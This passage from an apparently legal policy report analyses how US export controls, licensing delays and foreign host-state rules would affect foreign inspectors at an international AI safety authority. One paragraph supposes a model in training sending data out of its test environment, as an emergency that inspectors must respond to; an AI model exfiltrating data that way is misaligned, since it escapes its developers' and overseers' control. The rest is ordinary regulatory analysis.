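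The conflict is sharper outside the United States, where a company can face American penalties for ignoring an employee's background and local penalties for asking about it. WSGR writes that the ITAR put companies at risk under Australian, Canadian and European Union law by taking past citizenship and birthplace into account. Some European employers may not even be allowed to ask an employee's nationality.

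In Quebec, a Canadian trainee born in Haiti lost his place at Bell Helicopter because of the ITAR, and the company settled his discrimination complaint in 2008. In Australia, defense contractors including Boeing's local subsidiaries asked state tribunals for exemptions from equal-opportunity law so they could keep some workers off American projects. The tribunals granted them for limited periods and with conditions.

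The Supreme Court of Canada decided a related case in 2015. Bombardier had refused to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, after US authorities denied him a security clearance. Latif lost because there was not enough evidence linking the American decision to his ethnic or national origin. But the court warned that a company could be liable if it blindly followed a foreign authority's discriminatory decision. Although the case concerned flight training rather than an export license, the warning would apply equally to a Canadian lab that received a list of unacceptable inspectors from Washington.

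Until 2011, a foreign company that held ITAR material generally needed separate approval for employees who were nationals of another country. The State Department had come to think that such employees posed little threat, and allies resented the questions, so the department offered a compromise in 22 CFR 126.18. The rule lets an approved foreign company, government body or international organization share unclassified material with its regular employees, whatever their nationality, if it takes steps to prevent diversion. It can either rely on a security clearance from the host nation's government, or screen the employees for substantive contacts with countries such as China and Iran and have a nondisclosure agreement.

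Substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing business there, or payments from it. Under § 126.18, the Iranian-born Canadian's birthplace would therefore not disqualify her if she left Tehran at six and has no ties to Iran. But if she goes back every summer and owns a share of the family firm, the organization must presume a risk of diversion. Screening for contacts is a much better way to find a likely spy than checking passports, although it is more intrusive. The State Department has since added a provision on classified material for dual nationals of Britain or Australia and another country.

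Section 126.18 would still have limits for a safety authority. Someone must first obtain a license or other approval that names the authority as a recipient. The section then covers only people the authority employs directly, which may again leave out officials on loan from their governments. State also wrote it for organizations that receive American material abroad, so an authority with its office in California could not assume that it covers what the lab shows the authority's foreign members there. The section may therefore be more useful to inspectors in The Hague than to those working in an American data center.

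### Did Anthropic begin to check nationality?

After the June shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI companies should now consider internal controls to assess users' nationality. Some later accounts reported that Anthropic had already introduced them. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote that the company had updated its privacy policy after the order so that it could collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply. According to SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a "nationality-verification regime" was introduced.

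The published documents do not support either account. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new privacy policies shows that Anthropic published the new one on June 8, four days before the order. The policy allows the company to ask some users to verify their age or identity with a government document and a photo or video of their face. It lists the document number and date of birth as examples of the information on the document, but not nationality. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* adds that the changes apply only to consumer accounts. They would not cover an institute that tests models through the developer platform or an enterprise account.

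The plan for these checks also predated the dispute. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, Anthropic had announced measures against under-age users the previous December and its work with the verification company Persona in April. An Anthropic engineer said publicly that the June update was unrelated to Fable or Mythos. When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed to keep out foreign nationals. Anthropic did not mention a nationality check in its announcement, and there was no longer an export reason for one.

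Anthropic receives nationality data when a user verifies with a passport. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists compliance with legal obligations among the purposes of the checks. It also says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic can consult the records when it needs to. Anthropic could therefore use these records to comply with a future export order, at least for the users it has checked. No public statement shows that it has used them this way.

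Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October, users complained of being blocked from Claude immediately after uploading Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Some users with Chinese passports had passed the same check. Anthropic had not commented, and a letter to one blocked user cited usage policy violations without specifying them. These reports come from the users themselves and do not establish that nationality was the reason.

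Meduza found no restriction by nationality or citizenship in Anthropic's policy on supported regions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes the rules in force from November 12 as depending on where users are and who controls their company. But if the complaints are accurate, an inspector with a Russian passport could lose an ordinary account even though no export rule requires it, and might have to appeal without knowing why they lost it.

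A lab should find it much easier to check ten inspectors than hundreds of millions of customers, but a passport is not enough under either the EAR or the ITAR. The green-card holder's Chinese passport would wrongly suggest that she needs a license. For the EAR test, the lab needs the date of each citizenship and permanent residency to determine which came last. For the ITAR test, it also needs to know which citizenships a person has given up. A driver's license is even less useful, since most American states issue licenses that do not show citizenship. The lab has to ask each inspector for a history of citizenship and residency, and if some inspectors work in Europe or Canada, it needs local legal advice before asking.

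## Getting a license, and how long it takes

Each inspector who needs a license requires a separate application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returns any application that names more than one person, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). The lab is the applicant because it releases the technology. An inspector cannot apply for herself, and the authority would presumably apply only for releases between its own staff. The EAR does not oblige the lab to apply, so a lab that would rather avoid an inspection can delay the paperwork without breaking any export rule.

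### What the lab has to disclose

BIS asks for copies of the inspector's current passport, visa and work authorization, along with a resume and a letter of explanation. The resume lists her place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residency, her education, her past jobs with the employers' addresses, her publications, and any military service and rank. The lab has to explain any gaps. Birthplace is not part of the EAR's nationality test, but BIS uses the resume to judge the risk of diversion, so officials reviewing the Iranian-born Canadian's application will see where she was born. The lab will also end up with a detailed personal file on everyone who inspects it.

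In the letter of explanation, the lab identifies the technology, the exact address where it will release it, and what the inspector will do with it. BIS considers "for research purposes" too vague a description of that use. The lab is also supposed to describe the benefit it expects from her work, such as product improvements. BIS wrote these guidelines mainly for employers, and they are a poor fit for an inspector whose job is to find reasons to delay a product.

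The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, limits a license to the items, uses and parties that the lab described in its letter. If the lab writes that an inspector will test whether the model helps with pathogens, she may need another license before she uses the same weights to study deception. If the lab makes a false or misleading statement, the license is void from the day BIS issued it, and everything she has seen becomes an unlicensed export. The authority should therefore read the letter before the lab files it.

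The lab also has to state the technology's classification. If it is unsure, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is supposed to answer within 14 days. In fiscal year 2023, BIS took an average of 201 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

### Who reviews the application

The Defense, Energy and State departments may review any application, and the Justice Department may review those involving encryption. The departments can leave routine types of case to BIS. If they disagree about a case, it moves up through a series of committees, each with its own deadline.

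| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and decides it or refers it to the departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
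| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

A department that gives no reasoned recommendation within its 30 days is treated as having no objection. Few cases reach the review committees. In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications of all kinds, while the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases and the committee above it reviewed 45. The applicant may speak to the Operating Committee in person, but the rules give the authority no such right.

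Commerce imposed the June 2026 order alone, but it may have to consult three other departments before restoring a single inspector's access.

A review can also take longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while BIS waits for more information from the applicant, while officials check on the recipient through government channels, and while the State Department asks a foreign government for assurances about how the technology will be used. An inspector is supposed to take no instructions from her own government, so it would be awkward if her access depended on that government's promise about her work. Part 750 also sets no deadline for the President to decide.

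If BIS intends to refuse a license, it tells the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and gives it 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS changes its mind, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. If the lab doesn't want the inspector, it can choose not to respond or appeal.

### How many applications succeed

The latest worldwide totals for deemed exports are from 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed 1,457 applications for deemed exports and reexports that year, up from 924 in 2021, according to its *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022*. No worldwide approval rate or average processing time for these applications is readily available, although BIS web pages have listed a separate statistical report on them for 2018 to 2022. Outcomes for two nationalities give some idea.

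Chinese nationals are the largest group that the public figures identify. In 2020 BIS denied three of the 482 deemed-export license applications for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Those 482 were about 40% of all deemed-export applications that year. For 2022, a Commerce official put China-related applications at 5,064 including deemed exports, as reported in Sumaira FH's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (2023). *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, gives 4,553 without deemed exports. The difference suggests about 510 applications for Chinese nationals, or 35% of all deemed-export applications.

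Indian nationals accounted for 112 applications in 2022. BIS approved 102, denied one and returned nine without a decision. Over the five years from 2018, it approved 438 of 509, returned 70 and denied only that one. A return is much more likely than a denial, and it adds time because BIS treats a resubmitted application as new.

These figures are encouraging, but they probably overstate an inspector's chances. Companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal, and most of the people in these statistics were engineers and researchers whose employers wanted them at work. BIS's stated policy is to approve a deemed export if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions. It also applies the licensing policy for the technology involved, so a presumption of denial like the one in the rescinded control on model weights would count for more than a good personal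 record.

### Delays in 2025 and 2026

Without a separate figure for deemed exports, this report uses the average processing time for all Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses, which was 38 days in fiscal year 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 presents 62 days as a good result, well under the 90-day limit, in a year when a government shutdown slowed reviews for 43 days. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023.

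Timura and Toussaint (2026), however, wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years. A July 27, 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), attributes major delays to the loss of roughly 20% of the Commerce Department's staff. It also cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day rule.

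Both descriptions can be accurate. The average covers only the applications that BIS has finished processing, so an application that has waited a year without a decision does not raise it. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), an industry survey from August, describes applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most of the companies (56%) said comparable licenses used to take one to three months. Of the 20 companies that answered a question on the effects, seven (35%) cited delays to deemed-export licenses, which had hampered recruiting and research staffing. Seven is a small number, and all of them have an interest in faster licensing, but this is the only recent evidence here about people rather than goods.

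A license may be slow to arrive even for staff from friendly countries. Licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). BIS has not yet published an average for 2026.

### Conditions that come with the license

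A deemed-export license normally requires the lab to have a technology control plan, a written procedure for keeping controlled technology from people not authorized to see it. BIS looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation. In practice, the foreign employee often works in a particular room and uses an account that opens only files the license covers and records what she does.

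This may be a nuisance for an engineer, but it is more serious for an inspector. The lab can see which files she opens and in what order, and may guess what she suspects before she has finished. It can also refuse her a file by saying the plan does not cover it, and she may be unable to tell whether it is being careful or hiding something.

The inspector must certify in writing that she will not pass on the licensed technology without permission where the EAR require it. The lab's export-control officials must then ensure that she complies. The people she inspects therefore supervise her compliance, and if they dislike her report, they can accuse her of revealing too much in it. The accusation might be right, since her license does not allow her to share the lab's training methods with all the members.

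Other conditions tie her access to the United States as well as to the lab:

- **Visa.** The license is valid only while she holds a valid visa and the required work authorization. The host state can end her access by ending her visa, without touching the license.
- **Annual report.** The lab tells BIS each year whether her visa or employment has changed. If she has left, it also reports why and where she now works, if it knows.
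- **Place.** The lab has to list the addresses where it will release the technology. A surprise visit to a data center that is not on the list could fall outside the license.
- **Expiry.** A license generally lasts four years, long enough for a three-year term, but BIS can suspend or revoke it at any time without notice.

The lab cannot transfer the license to another company without BIS's written approval. If a joint project moved its work from one developer to another, its inspectors might have to wait again. An authority that oversaw three developers would need up to three licenses for each inspector.

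An authority could ask for conditions that protect it, such as a ban on the lab's managers reading the inspectors' access logs, but it could not be sure that BIS would keep them. Officials at the other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed conditions they had agreed on, without consulting them. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

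Separate applications for each person may be unnecessary. Under § 750.7(a)(3), a license to release technology to an entity also covers the foreign persons who are its permanent and regular employees at the facilities named on the license, unless a condition excludes certain countries. One license naming the authority could cover most of its staff, and new inspectors could start work without a new application. But the provision mentions technology but not source code, so it may not cover the training code, and officials on loan from their governments may not count as regular employees. The provision is also hard to reconcile with the rule of one person per application, which BIS wrote for a lab's own staff. An authority should have the lab ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which BIS is supposed to give within 30 days.

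### License exceptions for allied staff

A license exception lets a lab release technology without applying for a license, as long as it meets the conditions. Two ordinary exceptions could help inspectors from allied states. Strategic Trade Authorization, in § 740.20 of the EAR, covers many listed items for a group of favored countries including Britain, Canada, France and India. Technology and Software under Restriction, in § 740.6, covers a wider range of countries but only some of the technology that the United States controls for national-security reasons. Both require a written undertaking from the recipient.

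In the earlier example of a ten-member authority, Strategic Trade Authorization could give access to the two Britons, the Canadian, the French member and the Indian. With the two Americans and the green-card holder, that would make eight informed members, two more than the quorum. The Brazilian and the Chinese member would still lack access.

These exceptions work for individuals but may not work for the authority as a whole, because they depend on the recipient's country and a treaty organization doesn't have one. A lab could show a file to the French inspector under an exception but might be unable to send it to the authority's archive. Her written undertaking would also prevent her from sharing the file freely with her Brazilian colleague, so the authority would have to restrict what its staff share with one another.

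An exception also helps only if the rule imposing the license requirement allows it. The June 2026 order required an individual license, so ordinary exceptions did not apply. The EAR have a separate exception for governments and international organizations, including certain international inspectors, but BIS wrote it for particular bodies.

BIS has shown that it can relax the rules for allies. In December 2023 it issued three rules that eased license requirements and widened exceptions, partly to reward allies, according to LexBlog. After a 2024 rule reduced defense-related license requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom, applications for the two countries fell by about half in early 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). A rule like this helps an Australian inspector more than a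 fast license does, because the lab does not have to apply for one.

### Keeping existing staff at work

A new control is most disruptive on the day it takes effect, when it can shut out people who are already doing the work. When BIS imposed controls on quantum computing and on the technology for an advanced type of transistor on September 6, 2024, it dealt with this problem by issuing a general license, a standing permission that needs no application. The license let companies keep sharing the transistor technology with foreign employees and contractors who already worked for them. Companies could also keep releasing quantum technology to foreign staff, but had to report to BIS about people from China and certain other countries.

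BIS had been more generous in October 2022. Its new controls on advanced chips excluded certain deemed exports, so companies needed no license under those controls to release the technology even to Chinese nationals in the United States (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*). The Commerce Department's inspector general objected, warning in *Management Alert* (Scott, 2023) that the exclusion could pose a significant risk of releasing technology to China's military. A permission limited to existing staff is easier to defend, since the company has already vetted them and they already know much of what the control protects.

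The June 2026 order had no such clause, and Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait for the letter of June 26. A future control on models could copy the 2024 approach by exempting every inspector accredited on the day it takes effect. The exemption would have to name inspectors explicitly, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the lab. It would also be temporary, because new inspectors would not be covered. If a third of the original inspectors left each year and were replaced, the exemption would cover two-thirds of the staff after one year and nobody after three.

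### What the wait costs an authority

Suppose an authority has 30 foreign staff who all need licenses and serve three-year terms. About ten leave each year, so the lab has to file ten applications for their replacements. It can't file long before an inspector arrives, because BIS requires a valid visa with the application. If the lab files on each inspector's first day and the wait is the 2025 average of 62 days, the authority loses 10 × 62 = 620 staff-days of access a year. The 30 staff provide 30 × 365 = 10,950 calendar days a year, so the loss is 5.7%.

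| Wait per application | Where the figure comes from | Staff-days lost each year | Share of the total | Staff-days lost if all 30 apply at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | All BIS licenses, fiscal 2023 | 380 | 3.5% | 1,140 |
| 62 days | All BIS licenses, 2025 | 620 | 5.7% | 1,860 |
| 76 days | Chip exports to allies, early 2025 | 760 | 6.9% | 2,280 |
| 365 days | The shorter of the long waits in the US-China Business Council survey | 3,650 | 33% | 10,950 |

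If a license takes 62 days, the routine delay is tolerable. On average, fewer than two of the 30 inspectors would be waiting at any time, and they could prompt the model or develop tests on open models in the meantime. A one-year wait would be much worse, since it would take a third of each inspector's term. The estimate leaves out returned applications. If BIS returned 13% of them, the share it returned across all license applications in fiscal 2023, one or two of each year's ten inspectors would have to start the wait again.

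A 62-day wait for a license is too long in a safety incident. If a model in training begins to send data out of its test environment at two in the morning, the authority may have to tell its members by breakfast whether the lab should stop the run. Inspectors who already have licenses can start at once, provided that the lab described this kind of work in its letters. A specialist who flies in from Tokyo without a license cannot see the training code that day. BIS can issue emergency licenses, but Part 750 sets no faster deadline for deciding them, and they expire by the end of the calendar month after the month of issue.

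The authority is most exposed when a new control applies to all 30 people at once. The controls of June 2026 lasted 18 days. If a lab had applied for its foreign inspectors on the first evening and waited the average time, the licenses would have arrived about six weeks after the controls ended.

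## Choosing a host state: other countries' rules and the reach of US law

Because American licenses can be slow and the Commerce Department can shut out every foreign inspector in an afternoon, drafters may want to put a safety authority in another country, and they would find political support for doing so. Kerry (2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*) writes that some 46 governments are funding about 135 of their own AI projects, and that the June order gave them another reason to distrust American suppliers. He was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks set off a similar reaction in Europe.

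Some countries' laws on sharing technology with foreigners are much milder than the American rule, but an American model remains subject to American law even if the authority moves to one of them.

### What other hosts control at home

The table shows what happens when someone discloses technology on the host state's control list to a foreigner inside that state.

| Host | Does showing it to a foreigner at home need permission? | What the answer depends on | Main text |
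|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Often | The recipient's latest citizenship or permanent residency | EAR, § 734.13 |
| China | Yes, if a Chinese person or body provides it | The nationality of both sides | Export Control Law, article 2 |
| Japan | Yes, for non-residents and for residents under foreign influence | Residence and foreign ties | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, article 25 |
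| United Kingdom | Generally not | End use, mainly weapons of mass destruction | Export Control Order 2008 |
| European Union | Generally not, apart from some help to visitors | Residence and end use | Regulation 2021/821, articles 2 and 8 |
| Switzerland | Apparently not | Destination and end use | Goods Control Act |

**China.** The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers sending controlled items, including technical data, abroad. It also applies when a Chinese citizen, company or other organization provides them to "a foreign organization or foreigner". Article 2 has no exception for foreigners who live in China permanently, whereas the American deemed-export rule exempts green-card holders. Pillsbury's *China's Export Control Law Formally Enacted* (2020) compares the Chinese provision on foreigners to the American rule and warns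 that it could affect communication between Chinese and foreign colleagues in the same organization.

The Chinese rule also covers transfers by Chinese citizens and entities anywhere in the world, according to *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, a guide from Canada's Trade Commissioner Service. A Chinese inspector in Geneva who explains a controlled Chinese technique to a French colleague may therefore need a license from Beijing. An authority with Chinese staff faces this problem in any host state.

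The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) adds that "cooperation" and "assistance" can be exports, which describes joint testing fairly well. The Ministry of Commerce has 45 working days (about nine weeks) to decide on a license, close to the American average for 2025. But that period excludes time spent on expert opinions and on-site checks, and there is no time limit if the case must go to the State Council. An ordinary license allows one export to one end user. Inspectors who need repeated access would want the lab to have a general license, which lasts up to three years, but the lab can get one only if it has a working compliance system and a record of exporting the item.

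China's rules also bar the end user from passing a controlled item to anyone else without the Chinese government's consent, so the safety authority might need Beijing's approval before sending technical findings to its members. The government can also notify an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license because it may endanger national security, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter.

China also keeps a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, and that the revision is described as routine and not aimed at any country. The prohibited group would include the core technologies of large models trained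 on key sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also include AI agents that serve national defense and core government work, and foreign inspectors could not get a license for any of these prohibited technologies.

The draft is less strict about ordinary testing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through an API, the interface that lets a program send prompts to a model. If the final rules keep that exclusion, a foreign tester could prompt a Chinese model without an export license under the catalogue. Whether US law requires a license for such prompting has been in dispute since June. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including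 AI* (2026) reports that the proposal came while China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. On November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed.

China has already acted against an AI company that had left the country. Manus, a developer of AI agents, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, before Meta announced it would buy the company. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce began investigating whether the deal broke export-control and technology-transfer rules. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* describes the asset as a team, a system and operational know-how, not a conventional product. In March, Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving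 China, FT Says* (2026) relayed a report that officials had summoned two founders, both based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. In April the government ordered the parties to undo the sale. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) calls it unclear whether Beijing can block the purchase of a company no longer based in China, and quotes Meta as saying that the deal complied with the law.

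The Manus case is limited evidence about export law, because officials reportedly questioned the founders about foreign-investment rules and the final order concerned a foreign acquisition. It is better evidence of the risk to people who return to China. Moving the company to Singapore did not protect founders who went back to Beijing, and likewise basing an authority in Geneva would not protect a Chinese inspector who went home on leave.

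Article 25 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to provide listed technology to a non-resident, even inside Japan. A foreigner normally becomes a resident on starting work at an office in Japan or after six months in the country. So for years, a company in Tokyo could show listed technology to a newly hired foreign engineer without a license.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry narrowed this in a clarification that took effect in May 2022. Companies now have to treat some residents like non-residents because of their foreign ties:

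- people who work for a foreign government or company and have to follow its instructions
- people who receive large benefits from a foreign government, with a quarter of annual income as the guideline
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions

Japanese citizens can fall into these groups too. But an older provision matters more for a safety authority. It treats foreigners on official duty for a foreign government or an international organization as non-residents however long they stay, so a British inspector posted to Tokyo for five years would need permission to see listed technology throughout her posting. The 2022 clarification would mostly affect locally hired staff, such as a Japanese engineer who also has a contract with a foreign lab.

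**United Kingdom.** Britain has no general deemed-export rule. Under the Export Control Order 2008, a company needs a license to send listed technology abroad, whether by email or on paper. To share technology within the country, it generally needs a license only if it knows, or the government has told it, that the technology may be used abroad for weapons of mass destruction. The rules on technical assistance, which includes training and advice, also depend mainly on such end uses. A Korean inspector in London could read a British lab's training code without an export license, but might need one to email the code to Seoul if it was on the control list.

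A host agreement should also deal with British ministers' power under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to review and block deals that give someone control over valuable information or techniques. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The Act applies regardless of nationality, so it could conceivably cover a treaty that gave an authority the right to hold a British lab's weights.

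**European Union.** Regulation 2021/821 also concentrates on technology that leaves the territory. Sending technology electronically to a destination outside the EU counts as an export, and so does describing it over the telephone to someone there. The regulation's rules for people inside the EU resemble the British ones, but they add that technical assistance includes help given to "a resident of a third country temporarily present" in the EU. This covers a Korean inspector who flies to The Hague for a week but not a Korean colleague who has settled there.

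Even for the visitor, the lab generally needs permission only if the national authority has told it that the items may be used for certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in an embargoed country. Member states can add their own controls, so a drafter has to read Dutch or French law as well as the Regulation. A nationality test would be hard to defend in some member states. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected as discriminatory a rule that kept Iranian nationals out of certain nuclear courses and sites.

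If the joint lab developed its models in Europe without American technology, London or The Hague would be much easier seats than San Francisco. But most of the proposals discussed so far rely on American labs, American chips or both.

### How US law follows the model abroad

Items of US origin stay subject to the EAR everywhere. If an authority in Geneva sent an American lab's weights on to Tokyo, BIS would regard the transfer as a reexport from Switzerland to Japan, and the authority could violate the EAR even if it complied with every Swiss rule.

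A foreign product that contains American technology may fall outside US jurisdiction, but only if the American share is small. The limit is 10% of the product's value for any destination, and 25% for all but the most heavily embargoed countries. Suppose the authority writes a testing manual worth $1 million, of which $150,000 is controlled training methods from an American lab. At 15%, the manual would be subject to the EAR if sent to Iran, but not if sent to Japan. Before sending it to Japan on that basis, the authority must file a one-time report with BIS and wait 30 days for any objection. If the American share were $300,000, the manual would be subject to the EAR wherever it was sent.

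This exclusion does little for the model itself, because a copy of American weights is not a foreign product, and a version that the authority fine-tuned in Geneva would still get nearly all its value from the original. Encryption technology under ECCN 5E002 also has no minimum share, so a single controlled detail about how a lab protects its weights could make a Swiss security manual subject to the EAR. However, BIS tells companies not to use the end-use rules in part 744 to decide which American content counts toward the percentage. If a letter under part 744 were the only control on a model, material drawn from that model would not count.

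**Foreign direct product rules.** The EAR covers some items that are made outside the United States and contain no American parts. Section 734.9 covers a foreign-made item if it was made directly with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Most advanced AI chips fall under one of these rules because their makers in Taiwan and elsewhere depend on American design software and tools. The rule for advanced chips applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

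The January 2025 framework extended the idea to models. If a lab trained a model in Zurich on chips covered by the EAR, BIS treated the data center as the plant and the weights as its product. A Swiss lab with no American staff would have needed a US license to send weights above the threshold to Paris, unless an exception applied. Further training did not remove the weights from the rule. The rule has had nothing to apply to since November, when BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, the entry it depended on. Training a model abroad therefore offers more protection from US law now than it did in 2025.

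That could change, because BIS can also use an is-informed letter to bring one company's foreign-made items under § 734.9 and require a license for them. China has been building similar tools. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) compares the foreign reach of China's 2024 regulation to these two American doctrines. A model that drew on both American and Chinese technology might need both governments' permission to leave Switzerland.

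The November 2026 rule on remote access limits what foreign data centers can do with advanced American chips. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

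Data centers that work as one network count together. The rule also applies when an operator takes on a Chinese customer years after buying its chips. An operator that already served such customers above the threshold has until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get a license. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

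The rule does not restrict what a foreign inspector may learn. An authority in Geneva could run its tests on a Swiss server, and having a Chinese member would not make it an organization headquartered in China. But a joint lab that let a Chinese partner company train models in a Swiss data center would soon reach the threshold. The rule would therefore affect the US-Chinese lab that Goldstein and Salib propose, even if the lab were outside the United States.

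Some host states also became less attractive. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. A treaty body that wanted its own computers in Singapore could not use that exclusion.

The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) older view of cloud services without entirely overturning it. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so a host state that wants assurances about the next one should not talk only to BIS.

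### When third-country staff need no separate license

US law is more lenient in one respect if the authority is based abroad. A Swiss company that shows controlled American technology to a Brazilian employee in Geneva would normally be making a deemed reexport to Brazil, but section 734.20 of the EAR excludes many such cases. The section comes from 2013 guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security put into the regulations in 2016, according to its *Deemed Reexport Guidance*.

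Every route through § 734.20 starts from the same condition. The organization outside the United States must itself be authorized to receive the technology, because it has a license, because an exception applies, or because no license is necessary. It can then share the technology with a foreign national in any of these cases:

- **Her country could have received it anyway.** Under paragraph (a), the lab could have exported the technology to her latest country of citizenship or permanent residency without an individual license.
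- **She comes from a favored country.** Paragraph (b) covers permanent and regular employees who are nationals only of countries in a group called A:5, which includes Britain, France, India, Japan and Switzerland. The release has to take place in one of those countries or in the United States.
- **She has passed a check.** Paragraph (c) covers permanent and regular employees from other countries. As under § 126.18 of the ITAR, the organization needs procedures against diversion, and the employee needs either a host-government security clearance or a screening for contacts with arms-embargoed countries. Some British, Canadian, Australian and Dutch organizations can rely on arrangements their governments have made with Washington.

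The last route does not exclude anyone merely for being Chinese or Iranian. But a representative whom the Chinese government appoints and pays would almost certainly fail the screening unless BIS decided otherwise.

An authority should prefer government security clearances for its staff to screening them itself. An organization that screens its own staff must keep the screening records for at least five years and show them to BIS if it requests them for law-enforcement purposes. Most international bodies regard their files as immune from such requests. Clearances from the Swiss government would avoid this conflict, but the authority would then depend on Switzerland to vet its staff.

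### An authority in Geneva and weights from Texas

Suppose the ten-member authority from the earlier example moves to Geneva, and its members want to examine the weights of a model that an American lab trained in Texas.

If the US government requires no license, which is the normal position in December 2026, the lab can send the weights to Geneva and all ten members can study them. If it requires licenses only for China and similar states, the lab can still send the weights, and paragraph (a) covers every member from a country that needs no license. The Chinese member would not be allowed to study them, and the same would be true in Texas.

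The choice of seat matters most when the government requires a license for every destination and every foreign person. The table assumes that all ten are permanent and regular employees of the authority, and that any license names the authority without excluding anyone.

| Member | Texas, no license | Geneva, no license | Geneva, after the authority is licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US citizens | Access | No access | Access |
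| Chinese citizen with green card | Access | No access | Access while she keeps her US status |
| Two Britons | No access | No access | Access under (b) |
| French member | No access | No access | Access under (b) |
| Indian member | No access | No access | Access under (b) |
| Iranian-born Canadian | No access | No access | Access under (c), after a check |
| Brazilian member | No access | No access | Access under (c), after a check |
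| Chinese member | No access | No access | Only if BIS agrees |
| **Total** | **3** | **0** | **7 at once, 9 after checks** |

On the day of a new order, the inspectors are worse off in Geneva than in Texas. Sending the weights to Switzerland is an export even if only Americans will open them, so the two US citizens lose the access they would have kept in Texas. The inspectors cannot rely on leaving the weights in Texas and logging in from Geneva, because giving a foreign person abroad access to controlled technology may count as a release, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Re-Exports*.

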